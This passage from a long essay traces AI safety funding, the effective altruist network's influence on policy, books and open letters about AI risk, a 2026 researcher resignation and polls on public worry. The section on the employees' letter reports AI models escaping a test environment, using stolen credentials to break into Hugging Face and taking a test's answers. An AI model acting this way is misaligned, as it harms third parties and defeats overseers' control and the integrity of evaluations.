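The amount of money that followed depends on what counts as AI safety. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* collects several of the estimates in the table. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

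| Year | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | All spending on AI safety |
| 2019 | $40 million | Effective altruists' spending on AI safety |
| Around 2020 | Under $30 million a year | Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk |
| 2023 | $46 million | Open Philanthropy's grants for reducing risks from advanced AI |
| 2024 | $46 million | Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety only |
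| 2025 | $157 million | Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety only |
| 2025 | $400 million | Coefficient Giving's published grants from two funds, including policy and training |
| 2026 (expected) | $1 billion | Coefficient Giving's giving on AI safety |

Greaves and MacAskill used the figure for around 2020 when they argued that few people were working on the problem. It is hard to reconcile with the $40 million for 2019, which 80,000 Hours estimated from Open Philanthropy's own list of grants. This is partly because the foundation often makes large grants that cover several years, such as $11 million over five years to Russell's research centre at Berkeley, so the total for a single year can look unusually high or low.

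The two $46 million figures match only by coincidence. The 2023 figure covers work on risks from advanced AI and excludes subjects such as privacy, fairness and disinformation. The page for *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* also gives an estimate of $63.6 million for 2024. The $46 million figure for 2024 comes from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) and covers only technical research, as does the $157 million for 2025.

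The technical grants more than tripled in one year. This is a fairer measure of growth than the almost ninefold increase from $46 million in 2023 to $400 million in 2025. The $400 million leaves out the foundation's unpublished grants, but it includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general as well as the main AI programme, which was renamed Navigating Transformative AI to cover a broader range of work. Most of that work still aims to prevent catastrophes, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025).

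The $1 billion is a forecast from the summer of 2026. It would mean spending about as much on AI in one year as Coefficient Giving spent on all its causes in 2025. In his March 2026 letter, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time helping to start new organisations.

Coefficient Giving accounted for roughly 70% of what the main AI safety funders gave in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about $35 million that year. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, had briefly looked as if it would become a major rival to Coefficient Giving. It gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, but its parent company went bankrupt that November. The foundation that oversees OpenAI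 gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 but may give about $250 million in 2026.

### Turning readers into researchers

Berger recalls that a shortage of talented people held back the foundation's early work on AI, so it paid for training and small research centres. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project by students connected with a Stanford group on existential risk, who wanted to run a summer course for software engineers. The first round had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The project became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which now runs several rounds a year of about 100 people each and accepts 4–7% of applicants. MATS reports that more than 80% of its former scholars work full time in AI safety and security.

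The growth is impressive, but the 80% figure doesn't measure how many careers MATS changed. People who compete for a place already want to do this work, and some would have entered the field without the program.

Other grants paid for degrees. Open Philanthropy's *AI Scholarships* describes about $159,000 in funding for two researchers in 2018, as part of an effort to support people who were "value-aligned and qualified". The foundation was therefore selecting for values as well as ability. Its *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers* covers similar support for people who wanted to work on policy.

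80,000 Hours directed graduates to jobs through a board that sorts vacancies by cause. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who has studied the AI safety field, said on the philosophy podcast Overthink that the board's AI listings have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government (*AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*). She said newcomers to the field tended to come from computer science, engineering, mathematics, physics and philosophy, and had often read the same few books by Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill.

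A graduate student in computer science told Taillandier and colleagues that he had resisted the arguments for AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking more about population ethics and the value of future people's lives. This is unusually direct evidence that longtermist ideas, and not just fear of dying, changed somebody's career. Taillandier interviewed 46 people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism between 2016 and 2021, and the team later added 15 interviews on AI safety, but they did not count how many people gave similar accounts.

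Money also removed a practical obstacle that arguments could not. A computer science professor in the same study said he might work on AI safety if he were a better person, but that he would stop getting funding and could no longer support as many students. A donor with a few million dollars could replace that funding without changing the professor's ethics.

Ahmed's interviews suggest that many people joined for other reasons. Most people she met were very earnest, but not all believed in longtermism or called themselves effective altruists. Some people she knew in 2019 wore the movement's merchandise but said they didn't really identify with it and just liked the community.

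Many recruits went to AI companies, and in a field this small the same few people can be researchers, grantees and regulators within a decade. Amodei and Christiano each led safety work at OpenAI. Amodei left to start Anthropic, and Christiano left to found the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that produced METR, the evaluator whose estimates of AI progress appeared earlier. Christiano then became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces these connections and adds that Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, which the article discloses is also Transformer's main funder.

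### An "epistemic community"

Ahmed's study is the best-known attempt to describe how this network holds together. She did the research with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang, colleagues at Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP). They argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", a network whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge.

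*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a study that began in 2022 with the people and projects funded by the FTX Future Fund, then moved on to observing web forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. For a companion project, people who work on alignment described their daily work. The study identifies four ways the AI safety community grows and spreads its ideas.

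Career advice and web forums bring people in and give them somewhere to talk. Ahmed thinks many of them were looking for a place to discuss these ideas without stigma. They can also publish research on the forums without waiting for academic reviewers. To join the Alignment Forum, where many specialists post, newcomers have to win the trust of existing members, even if they work on alignment professionally.

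Forecasting turns a vague worry into probabilities and dates that donors and students can act on. The FTX Future Fund, for example, gave $250,000 towards a survey of AI researchers on when machines would exceed human performance. Such surveys are useful evidence, but their funders already think the answer is important.

*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from an August 2026 conference, examines experiments that make speculative risks from rogue AI concrete, for instance by stress-testing a system or showing that a feared behaviour can occur. It also maps co-authorship and finds that researchers with credentials in both academia and industry link universities to companies.

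Open Philanthropy gave $1,433,000 to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, for a fellowship for philosophers and for prizes at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Prizes attract people who would never join a forum. A researcher can enter for the money or the prestige and learn AI safety's problems and vocabulary along the way.

The study is convincing about how the community works. It is weaker evidence of how much longtermism matters to AI safety as a whole, because it started with the grantees of a longtermist fund and so was likely to find many longtermists. Its definition of AI safety has a similar effect. Ahmed and her colleagues wrote that practitioners generally want to prevent catastrophic long-term events caused by machine learning. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes this as an example of a common definition that concentrates on future catastrophes,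 so that people who make present-day systems safer hardly count as working on AI safety. The study also describes the community's influence on policy as growing, but observing forums and prizes can't show what a government would have done without them.

### Fellows in Washington

Open Philanthropy publicly acknowledged that it hoped to affect policy. The foundation's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* begins with the break-up of the Soviet Union, when people feared that some of its 27,000 nuclear weapons would reach terrorists or hostile states. Two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, paid for a task force that produced an influential report on the danger. The example suggests that Open Philanthropy wanted its own grants to produce expert advice that would be ready when officials needed it.

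It paid for much of that advice. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $55 million before the think tank opened in 2019, and another $42 million in 2021. The first grant is larger than the $40 million that 80,000 Hours estimated the whole movement spent on AI safety in 2019, so the estimate must have left the grant out or spread it over several years. In spring 2023, it gave the RAND Corporation, a much older think tank, $5.5 million for work on AI and $10 million for work on biological threats.

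These sums come from an October 2023 Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It dealt mainly with a smaller grant of nearly $3 million, which Open Philanthropy set aside in 2022 for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The institute is a non-profit that places technology specialists in government and pays their salaries. A 1970 law permits this, and other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, pay for similar fellows.

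Politico found more than a dozen Horizon AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI. His fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House and Senate committees that deal with science and commerce.

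Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, stressed that Horizon was independent and said the foundation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became a separate legal entity. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. He did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

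An August 2022 document from Open Philanthropy complicates these replies. The foundation wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. It seems to have wanted people who took catastrophic risks seriously, which is much less than telling them what to do.

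The funding and placements are well documented, but the evidence that fellows changed policy is much weaker. Photographs showed two of them at a closed Senate meeting on AI, and Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows would help draft legislation. The offices described more modest roles. Young's spokesperson said his fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on a law about computer chips and science funding. Heinrich's office said that senior staff always supervised its fellow. These offices had an obvious reason to play down outside influence, and Blumenthal's would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Still, Politico did not identify any clause, vote or decision that a fellow had changed.

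Licensing is the policy most likely to show an effect, but several people were pushing for it at once. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom Politico called a well-known effective altruist, wrote in April 2023 that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also urged Congress to license AI developers. A senator who came to favour licensing could have got the idea from either man, a fellow or their own staff.

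Alstott also testified before a Senate panel that September. Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator, said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". His remark is the clearest sign in the investigation that someone in the network affected a legislator, though "underscored" suggests he was already frightened.

A few days after the investigation appeared, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington" and that its fellows were directly influencing AI policy. Politico had reported that they appeared to be taking direct roles in writing bills. According to the same Fortune article, five of the largest technology companies together spent almost $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 23 times the initial grant for Horizon's fellows. A salaried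 expert inside an office may well achieve more per dollar than a lobbyist outside it, but nobody has measured this.

Supporters and critics agreed that the network succeeded partly because Congress had very few staff who understood the technology. Zwetsloot said he hoped that programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. The shortage made the fellows more useful and probably more influential. Without them, it might have led the same offices to rely more on company lobbyists, so the fellows may have changed who advised Congress but not how much outside advice it took.

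Critics accused the foundation of hiding its connections to AI companies and of drawing attention away from present harms.

### Britain's summit

Politico made a bolder claim about Britain, reporting that researchers with ties to effective altruism, whose main concern was long-term danger, were now mostly in charge of the country's work on regulating advanced AI. The article appeared about three weeks before the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. People who think the movement captured British policy often point to the summit, which concentrated on the most advanced systems. But Politico made its claim in a single sentence, in which it named no researcher, post or decision and referred to regulation in general rather than the summit.

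On 24 April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. This became the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers called a "start-up inside government". The £100 million was more than twice what Open Philanthropy spent worldwide that year on reducing risks from advanced AI, so the government was not depending on the foundation's money.

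Open Philanthropy says its early commitment to AI safety contributed to greater awareness of the risks. It points to press coverage of the Center for AI Safety, to which it had given $5.2 million in late 2022. The centre organised the statement on extinction that many AI researchers and executives signed in May 2023. The statement may have helped to shape the summit, but it cannot explain the decision to give the taskforce £100 million, which was made about a month earlier.

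The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is an obvious rival explanation, since ministers would have had to respond to it even if effective altruism had not existed. The movement could still have affected which dangers ministers took most seriously, because it had spent years training people to answer that question. Showing that it did would require evidence of who drafted the summit's agenda, what they first proposed, and which alternatives ministers rejected.

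## Books, open letters and resignations

The statement on extinction that preceded the Bletchley summit was one of many public appeals. Between 2014 and 2026, people who feared advanced AI made their case in four well-known books, five open letters or short statements, and a resignation post with more than 115 million views. Some wanted readers to care about trillions of people who might live in the distant future, while others wrote about people who could die within a few years. Comparing the appeals helps show how much of the longtermist argument the public heard beyond its conclusion that AI risk deserves priority.

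### Agenda-setting and framing

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which subjects people consider important, whatever their opinions about them. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the term in 1972, after interviewing 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The issues these voters called most important closely matched the ones that filled the news. This match couldn't show that coverage was the cause, so Shanto Iyengar and colleagues later ran experiments in which people watched edited television news for several days. Viewers who saw extra stories about a problem, such as weak national defence, generally came to rate it as more important.

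Framing is the choice of which aspect of an issue to stress. In 1993 Robert Entman, a communication scholar, wrote that a frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy. A longtermist might describe human extinction as the loss of an immense future, blame technology for advancing faster than our wisdom, and ask for more research. A researcher leaving an AI company might describe the same event as the death of everyone alive, blame the companies for racing, and ask governments to stop them.

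An appeal can therefore put a subject on the agenda even if nobody accepts its frame. This happened to AI extinction more than once.

### Three books by philosophers

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, while running the Future of Humanity Institute. Most of the book is about how a machine might overtake us, why it might pursue goals its makers never intended, and why it would be hard to control. The distant future gets far less space. In a boxed passage, Bostrom estimates that at least 10⁵⁸ human lives could one day run on computers across the universe. If the happiness of each life were a single tear of joy, he writes, the tears could refill the Earth's oceans every second for far longer than the universe has existed. Near the end, he calls reducing existential risk our main moral priority, at least from an impersonal and secular point of view.

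A reader could skip both passages and still finish the book frightened of AI. When Musk recommended it on Twitter that August, he wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons and didn't mention the 10⁵⁸ lives. Bill Gates also recommended the book, and it became a bestseller.

Ord gave the moral argument a much larger place in *The Precipice*, which came out in March 2020. Besides the interests of future people, he appealed to the interests of people alive today, our debt to the generations who built civilization, virtues such as prudence, and the possibility that we are the only intelligent beings in the universe.

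Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century is easy to remember, and it became the book's best-known number. In *Selling "longtermism"* (Torres, 2022), Émile Torres, a former longtermist who became one of the movement's fiercest critics, points out that these are the odds of Russian roulette. Torres suspects that Ord wanted a figure alarming enough to attract money but not so alarming that people would give up, but offers no direct evidence for this guess about his motives.

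Of the three books, MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022, was the first written mainly to persuade the public of longtermism by name. One of his examples is a hiker who drops a glass bottle and leaves the pieces on the path. If a child will cut herself on them, it hardly matters whether this happens next week or in a hundred years. Most people agree with this at once, and the example doesn't depend on expected-value calculations or on people settling other galaxies.

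Torres lists articles by or about MacAskill in the New York Times, the New Yorker, the Guardian, the BBC and Time, and calls them a "media blitz" by a movement that had long paid attention to its image. Its early members had voted for the name "effective altruism" over alternatives such as "Big Visions Network", and the Centre for Effective Altruism gave supporters written advice on answering journalists. Torres put the money committed to the movement at $46.1 billion, though most of this was the paper wealth of a few donors. While promoting the book, MacAskill also pointed readers who wanted to help towards a new Longtermism Fund, run by Giving What We Can.

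Advertising a book isn't sinister, and most charities advise their supporters about the press. Torres's criticism of what MacAskill left out is stronger. A year earlier, MacAskill and Greaves had used a scenario with 10⁴⁵ digital people in the Milky Way. In the book, he mentions digital minds as possible replacements for human workers but not as a vast future population. When a Reddit user asked whether the book covered the subject, he replied that he had wanted to discuss it but had run out of space. Torres suspects MacAskill was afraid of sounding too strange. Whatever the reason, the public campaign for longtermism left out the digital people who account for its largest population figures.

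The book also came out three months before ChatGPT. When AI became front-page news, the best-known appeals were short statements written so that as many people as possible would sign them.

### Letters for people who disagree

The Future of Life Institute had tried this approach in January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico. Its open letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Hawking, Musk, the founders of DeepMind and thousands of others signed. Tallinn had co-founded the institute and also gave it money, and Musk gave $10 million that paid for the research grants that followed. The letter emphasizes what AI could do for humanity, such as ending disease and poverty, and doesn't mention extinction. Most of the discussion of losing control is in a separate document on research priorities, so a computer scientist who thought Bostrom was badly wrong could still sign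 the letter.

By March 2023, the institute had also received cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the Ethereum network. That month it took a more confrontational approach, publishing an open letter that called on every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, Russell and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, though the total is only a rough guide because the early list contained some false names. In the letter, the institute asked whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, take all the jobs, and eventually outnumber and replace us. It did not mention the value of distant generations, although it cited *Superintelligence* in a footnote along with about a dozen other works.

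Yudkowsky refused to sign the open letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. In a Time article a week later, he wrote that if anyone built superhuman AI under present conditions, literally everyone on Earth would die. He described the grief of a parent whose daughter has lost her first tooth and may never grow up. The next day, a reporter quoted his warning to the president's spokeswoman at a White House briefing on live television, and people in the room laughed.

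In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had supported, published a one-sentence appeal: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the sentence to the European Parliament.

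The sentence gives no reason why extinction would be bad, so a longtermist concerned about 10²⁴ future people and a father concerned about his two daughters could both sign it. Its only real framing is the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which presents AI as the kind of danger that governments already have a duty to prevent.

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody can reliably choose the systems' goals. They conclude that a superhuman system with slightly wrong goals would kill everyone while pursuing them, and they call for an international ban on building such systems.

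A month later, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Hinton, Prince Harry, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. They probably did not share a theory of population ethics. The statement listed the loss of jobs, freedom and dignity, threats to national security and, at the end, extinction.

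### The employees' letter

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the answers to a cybersecurity test they were being given.

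On 28 July, soon after this disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI systems might soon do AI research themselves, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Notebookcheck named the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI as the organisers.

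The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and more than 1,200 by the second. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. Many of the signers were building the systems they were worried about, which gave the letter an authority that earlier letters lacked and gave the signers a reason to ask for something modest. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signers he had spoken to wanted the ability to slow down later, under rules that would also bind their rivals, but didn't want a pause.

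The statement mentions neither extinction nor distant generations, but some signers were blunter in the personal comments published with it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries had to coordinate "to survive". By November, open letters had become common enough for Jason Pielemeier, who runs the Global Network Initiative, to compare four recent ones in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026).

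### A resignation in September 2026

On 8 September, six weeks after the letter, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He explained his decision on an X account with fewer than a hundred followers. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his accusation against both companies: "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

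He thought his colleagues' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he didn't accuse them of faking it. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He was concerned that companies under pressure to race would eventually do so. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares vested, so he no longer stood to gain from exaggerating the power of its products, though he still owned a stake in OpenAI.

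Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within about a day that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

This reply probably mattered as much as the resignation. Coxon had made a claim about what other people in the industry believed, and one of the most senior of those people had now confirmed it under his own name. Two other safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account as well. (Benton had left Anthropic in August with a warning of his own.)

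By Wednesday, Coxon's post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives comparable figures for two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, in which he complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that the world was in peril, drew about a million in two days. Coxon's post had about 19 times as many views as Leike's and over 100 times as many as Sharma's. One person can account for several views, so Lichtenberg goes too far in treating Coxon's views as 100 million accounts showing that the public is now open to the idea.

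Coxon's argument was not new, so something else must explain the difference. Lichtenberg points to the growing opposition to data centres, which had given many Americans a separate reason to distrust AI companies. He also suggests there may have been an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it to others. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the number of views is not evidence that Coxon was right or that he was more credible than Leike.

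Both explanations are plausible, but neither fully explains why Sharma's post did so much worse. By Lichtenberg's account, Sharma resigned almost exactly when opinion was turning against data centres. The employees' letter and the break-in at Hugging Face both came between the two resignations. By September, a journalist who doubted that AI could escape human control had a recent example to consider. Luck must also have played a part.

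Politicians responded within two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development.

### The company heads respond

The heads of the largest companies responded on Saturday 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of their statements. At 10 a.m. in New York, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower progress. An hour later, Musk, who had signed the 2023 pause letter and now ran a rival AI company, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30. At 7 p.m. Hassabis, now the chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

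*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) focuses on the next few years and on people who are already alive. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in the Hugging Face incident a group of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also explained why he didn't want to lose the benefits of AI by writing about his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

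Amodei took the word "pacing" from the employees' letter, which he had signed, and distinguished it from stopping. He thought the earlier idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. This is the same nearsightedness that worried Ord in 2014. If Amodei is right, the 2023 letter made slowing AI a public question more than three years before slowing it was a good idea. That may count as a success for people who think early preparation includes getting the public used to an idea.

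Not everyone agreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called talk of armageddon irresponsible, and President Trump said that a capable president was guardrail enough. By 16 September, an ABC News headline described the industry as divided over the slowdown (*Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). The companies also had selfish reasons to sound cautious. Writing 51 days before the midterm elections, Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be their only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

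### Where Coxon came from

The Wall Street Journal published a profile of Coxon that the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026). *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) retells the profile and describes his background. Coxon came across *Superintelligence* at school in Oxford. He won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2016 and studied mathematics at Cambridge, graduating around the time OpenAI released GPT-3, which amazed him. He then joined London's rationalist community and lived at Newspeak House, a shared home and events venue for people interested in technology and politics. He has said he identifies with rationalist thinking but not with some associated habits, such as veganism and polyamory.

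Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long wanted to build human-level AI, thinks Jacob Coxon's background changes how his exit from the industry should be understood. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) describes Coxon as a long-time believer in AI doom who entered the industry to change it from within and then timed his exit for maximum effect. Goertzel reports that in 2022 Coxon received about $20,000 from a scholarship programme, funded by Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, for work on the long-term future. He relies on another group's reading of the foundation's filings and admits that the exact figure is "online gossip".

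If Coxon did receive the scholarship, longtermist money helped the career of the person who did most to publicize AI risk in 2026. That would matter for the history, but wouldn't show he planned the resignation years in advance. The retelling of the Journal's profile describes a much less determined man, whom a former colleague called a "normal researcher". He tried commodity trading first. He noticed when safety researchers left OpenAI but wasn't alarmed, because he assumed governments would step in if necessary. He moved to Anthropic partly because he thought it was more open about the risks. He was shaken when METR's report in late August showed that the Hugging Face incident was worse than people had first understood.

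Goertzel's claim about the network around Coxon is better supported. On a walk in Berkeley, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had encouraged Coxon to resign. Kokotajlo and other AI safety advocates were sharing the post within minutes. This network can explain how Coxon, who had almost no followers, got his first few thousand readers, but not the other hundred million views.

The profile also led some journalists to longtermism for the first time. On 17 September, *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*, published on the American political site Talking Points Memo, described effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism, at least in their popular forms, as a mixture of absurd and nonsensical ideas. The writer was troubled that so many people warning about AI came from these circles, but added that the absurdity of their philosophy didn't mean AI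 was safe. The article, which appeared nine days after the warning itself, presented longtermism as a reason to distrust the people giving the warning.

### Argument or conclusion?

The table compares the ten appeals. The second column includes only the better-known backers.

| Appeal | Who was behind it | Signers or reach | What it stresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | Bostrom, Future of Humanity Institute | Bestseller; Musk and Gates recommended it | Losing control of AI, with short passages on the distant future |
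| Research letter (2015) | Future of Life Institute; Tallinn and Musk | Thousands, including Hawking and DeepMind's founders | Benefits to society |
| *The Precipice* (2020) | Ord, Future of Humanity Institute | Boris Johnson quoted Ord at the United Nations | Distant generations, along with people alive now and in the past |
| *What We Owe the Future* (2022) | MacAskill | Major newspapers and magazines | Distant generations |
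| Pause letter (March 2023) | Future of Life Institute; Musk, Tallinn and Buterin | Over 30,000 | Jobs, truth and control of civilization |
| Extinction statement (May 2023) | Center for AI Safety; Open Philanthropy | Leading researchers and company heads | Extinction, with no reason given |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI | Bestseller | Deaths of people alive now |
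| Superintelligence statement (October 2025) | Future of Life Institute | Over 100,000 | Jobs, freedom, security and extinction |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI | Over 1,200 AI company employees | Losing control of AI |
| Resignation post (September 2026) | Coxon | Over 115 million views | Deaths of people alive now |

Of the works in the table, only the three books by Oxford philosophers appeal to the interests of distant generations, and Bostrom's does so briefly. The five letters and statements do not use this longtermist argument, and neither does Coxon's post. All three books came out before ChatGPT. This suggests that concern about AI risk spread much more widely than the longtermist argument for it.

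The difference is partly due to length. A philosopher writing a book has 300 pages to defend a premise, while the organisers of an open letter have a few sentences. They may be convinced longtermists and still leave longtermism out, as Nanda and Alexander advised in 2022. The table therefore shows what the public heard but not the organisers' motives.

The conclusion also changed as it reached the public. A longtermist who accepts Ord's estimates would put AI well ahead of nuclear war, but the signers of the 2023 statement put the two dangers side by side. Their position is reasonable for someone who considers only people alive today, and it is weaker than what Greaves and MacAskill set out to prove. Longtermists also cannot take full credit for the conclusion, because Yudkowsky reached a stronger version by thinking about machines.

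The longtermist argument may have had more influence through a few important readers than through the general public. Musk, Karnofsky and Coxon all read *Superintelligence*, and each later drew money or attention to AI risk. But it is hard to tell which part of the book affected them. Karnofsky believed the stakes were enormous before he read it. Musk's comparison with nuclear weapons and Coxon's warning about the end of the decade both fit Bostrom's chapters on control better than his passage about tears of joy.

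Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, was the most prominent politician to repeat the longtermists' reasoning in public, but he used it to urge governments to cut carbon emissions rather than to warn about AI. In September 2021 he told the United Nations General Assembly that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which makes humanity a teenager, and he quoted Ord's remark that we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble.

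## What polls and experiments show about the effect on opinion

Within days of Coxon's resignation, pollsters asked Americans whether AI might destroy humanity. They found widespread worry, though the amount depended heavily on how the question was worded. Longtermists could have contributed to this worry by persuading the public directly, or by persuading some of the scientists and company heads who later warned the public. Surveys can put a rough limit on the direct effect but can hardly measure the indirect one.

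### Opinion in September 2026

Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, starting the day after the company heads called for slower progress. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, including 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's.

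The figure was higher, at 73%, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September. It found 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Most of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of something other than a machine takeover. Longtermists worry about misuse too, as in Greaves and MacAskill's example of a dictator with an AI army, but the best-known warnings are about losing control of the machines.

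CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that they want companies to slow AI development but not stop it. The Economist/YouGov (2026) poll of 18–21 September included 1,401 registered voters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

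The political difference is new. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives. Any explanation of why Americans became more worried also has to explain why conservatives did not.

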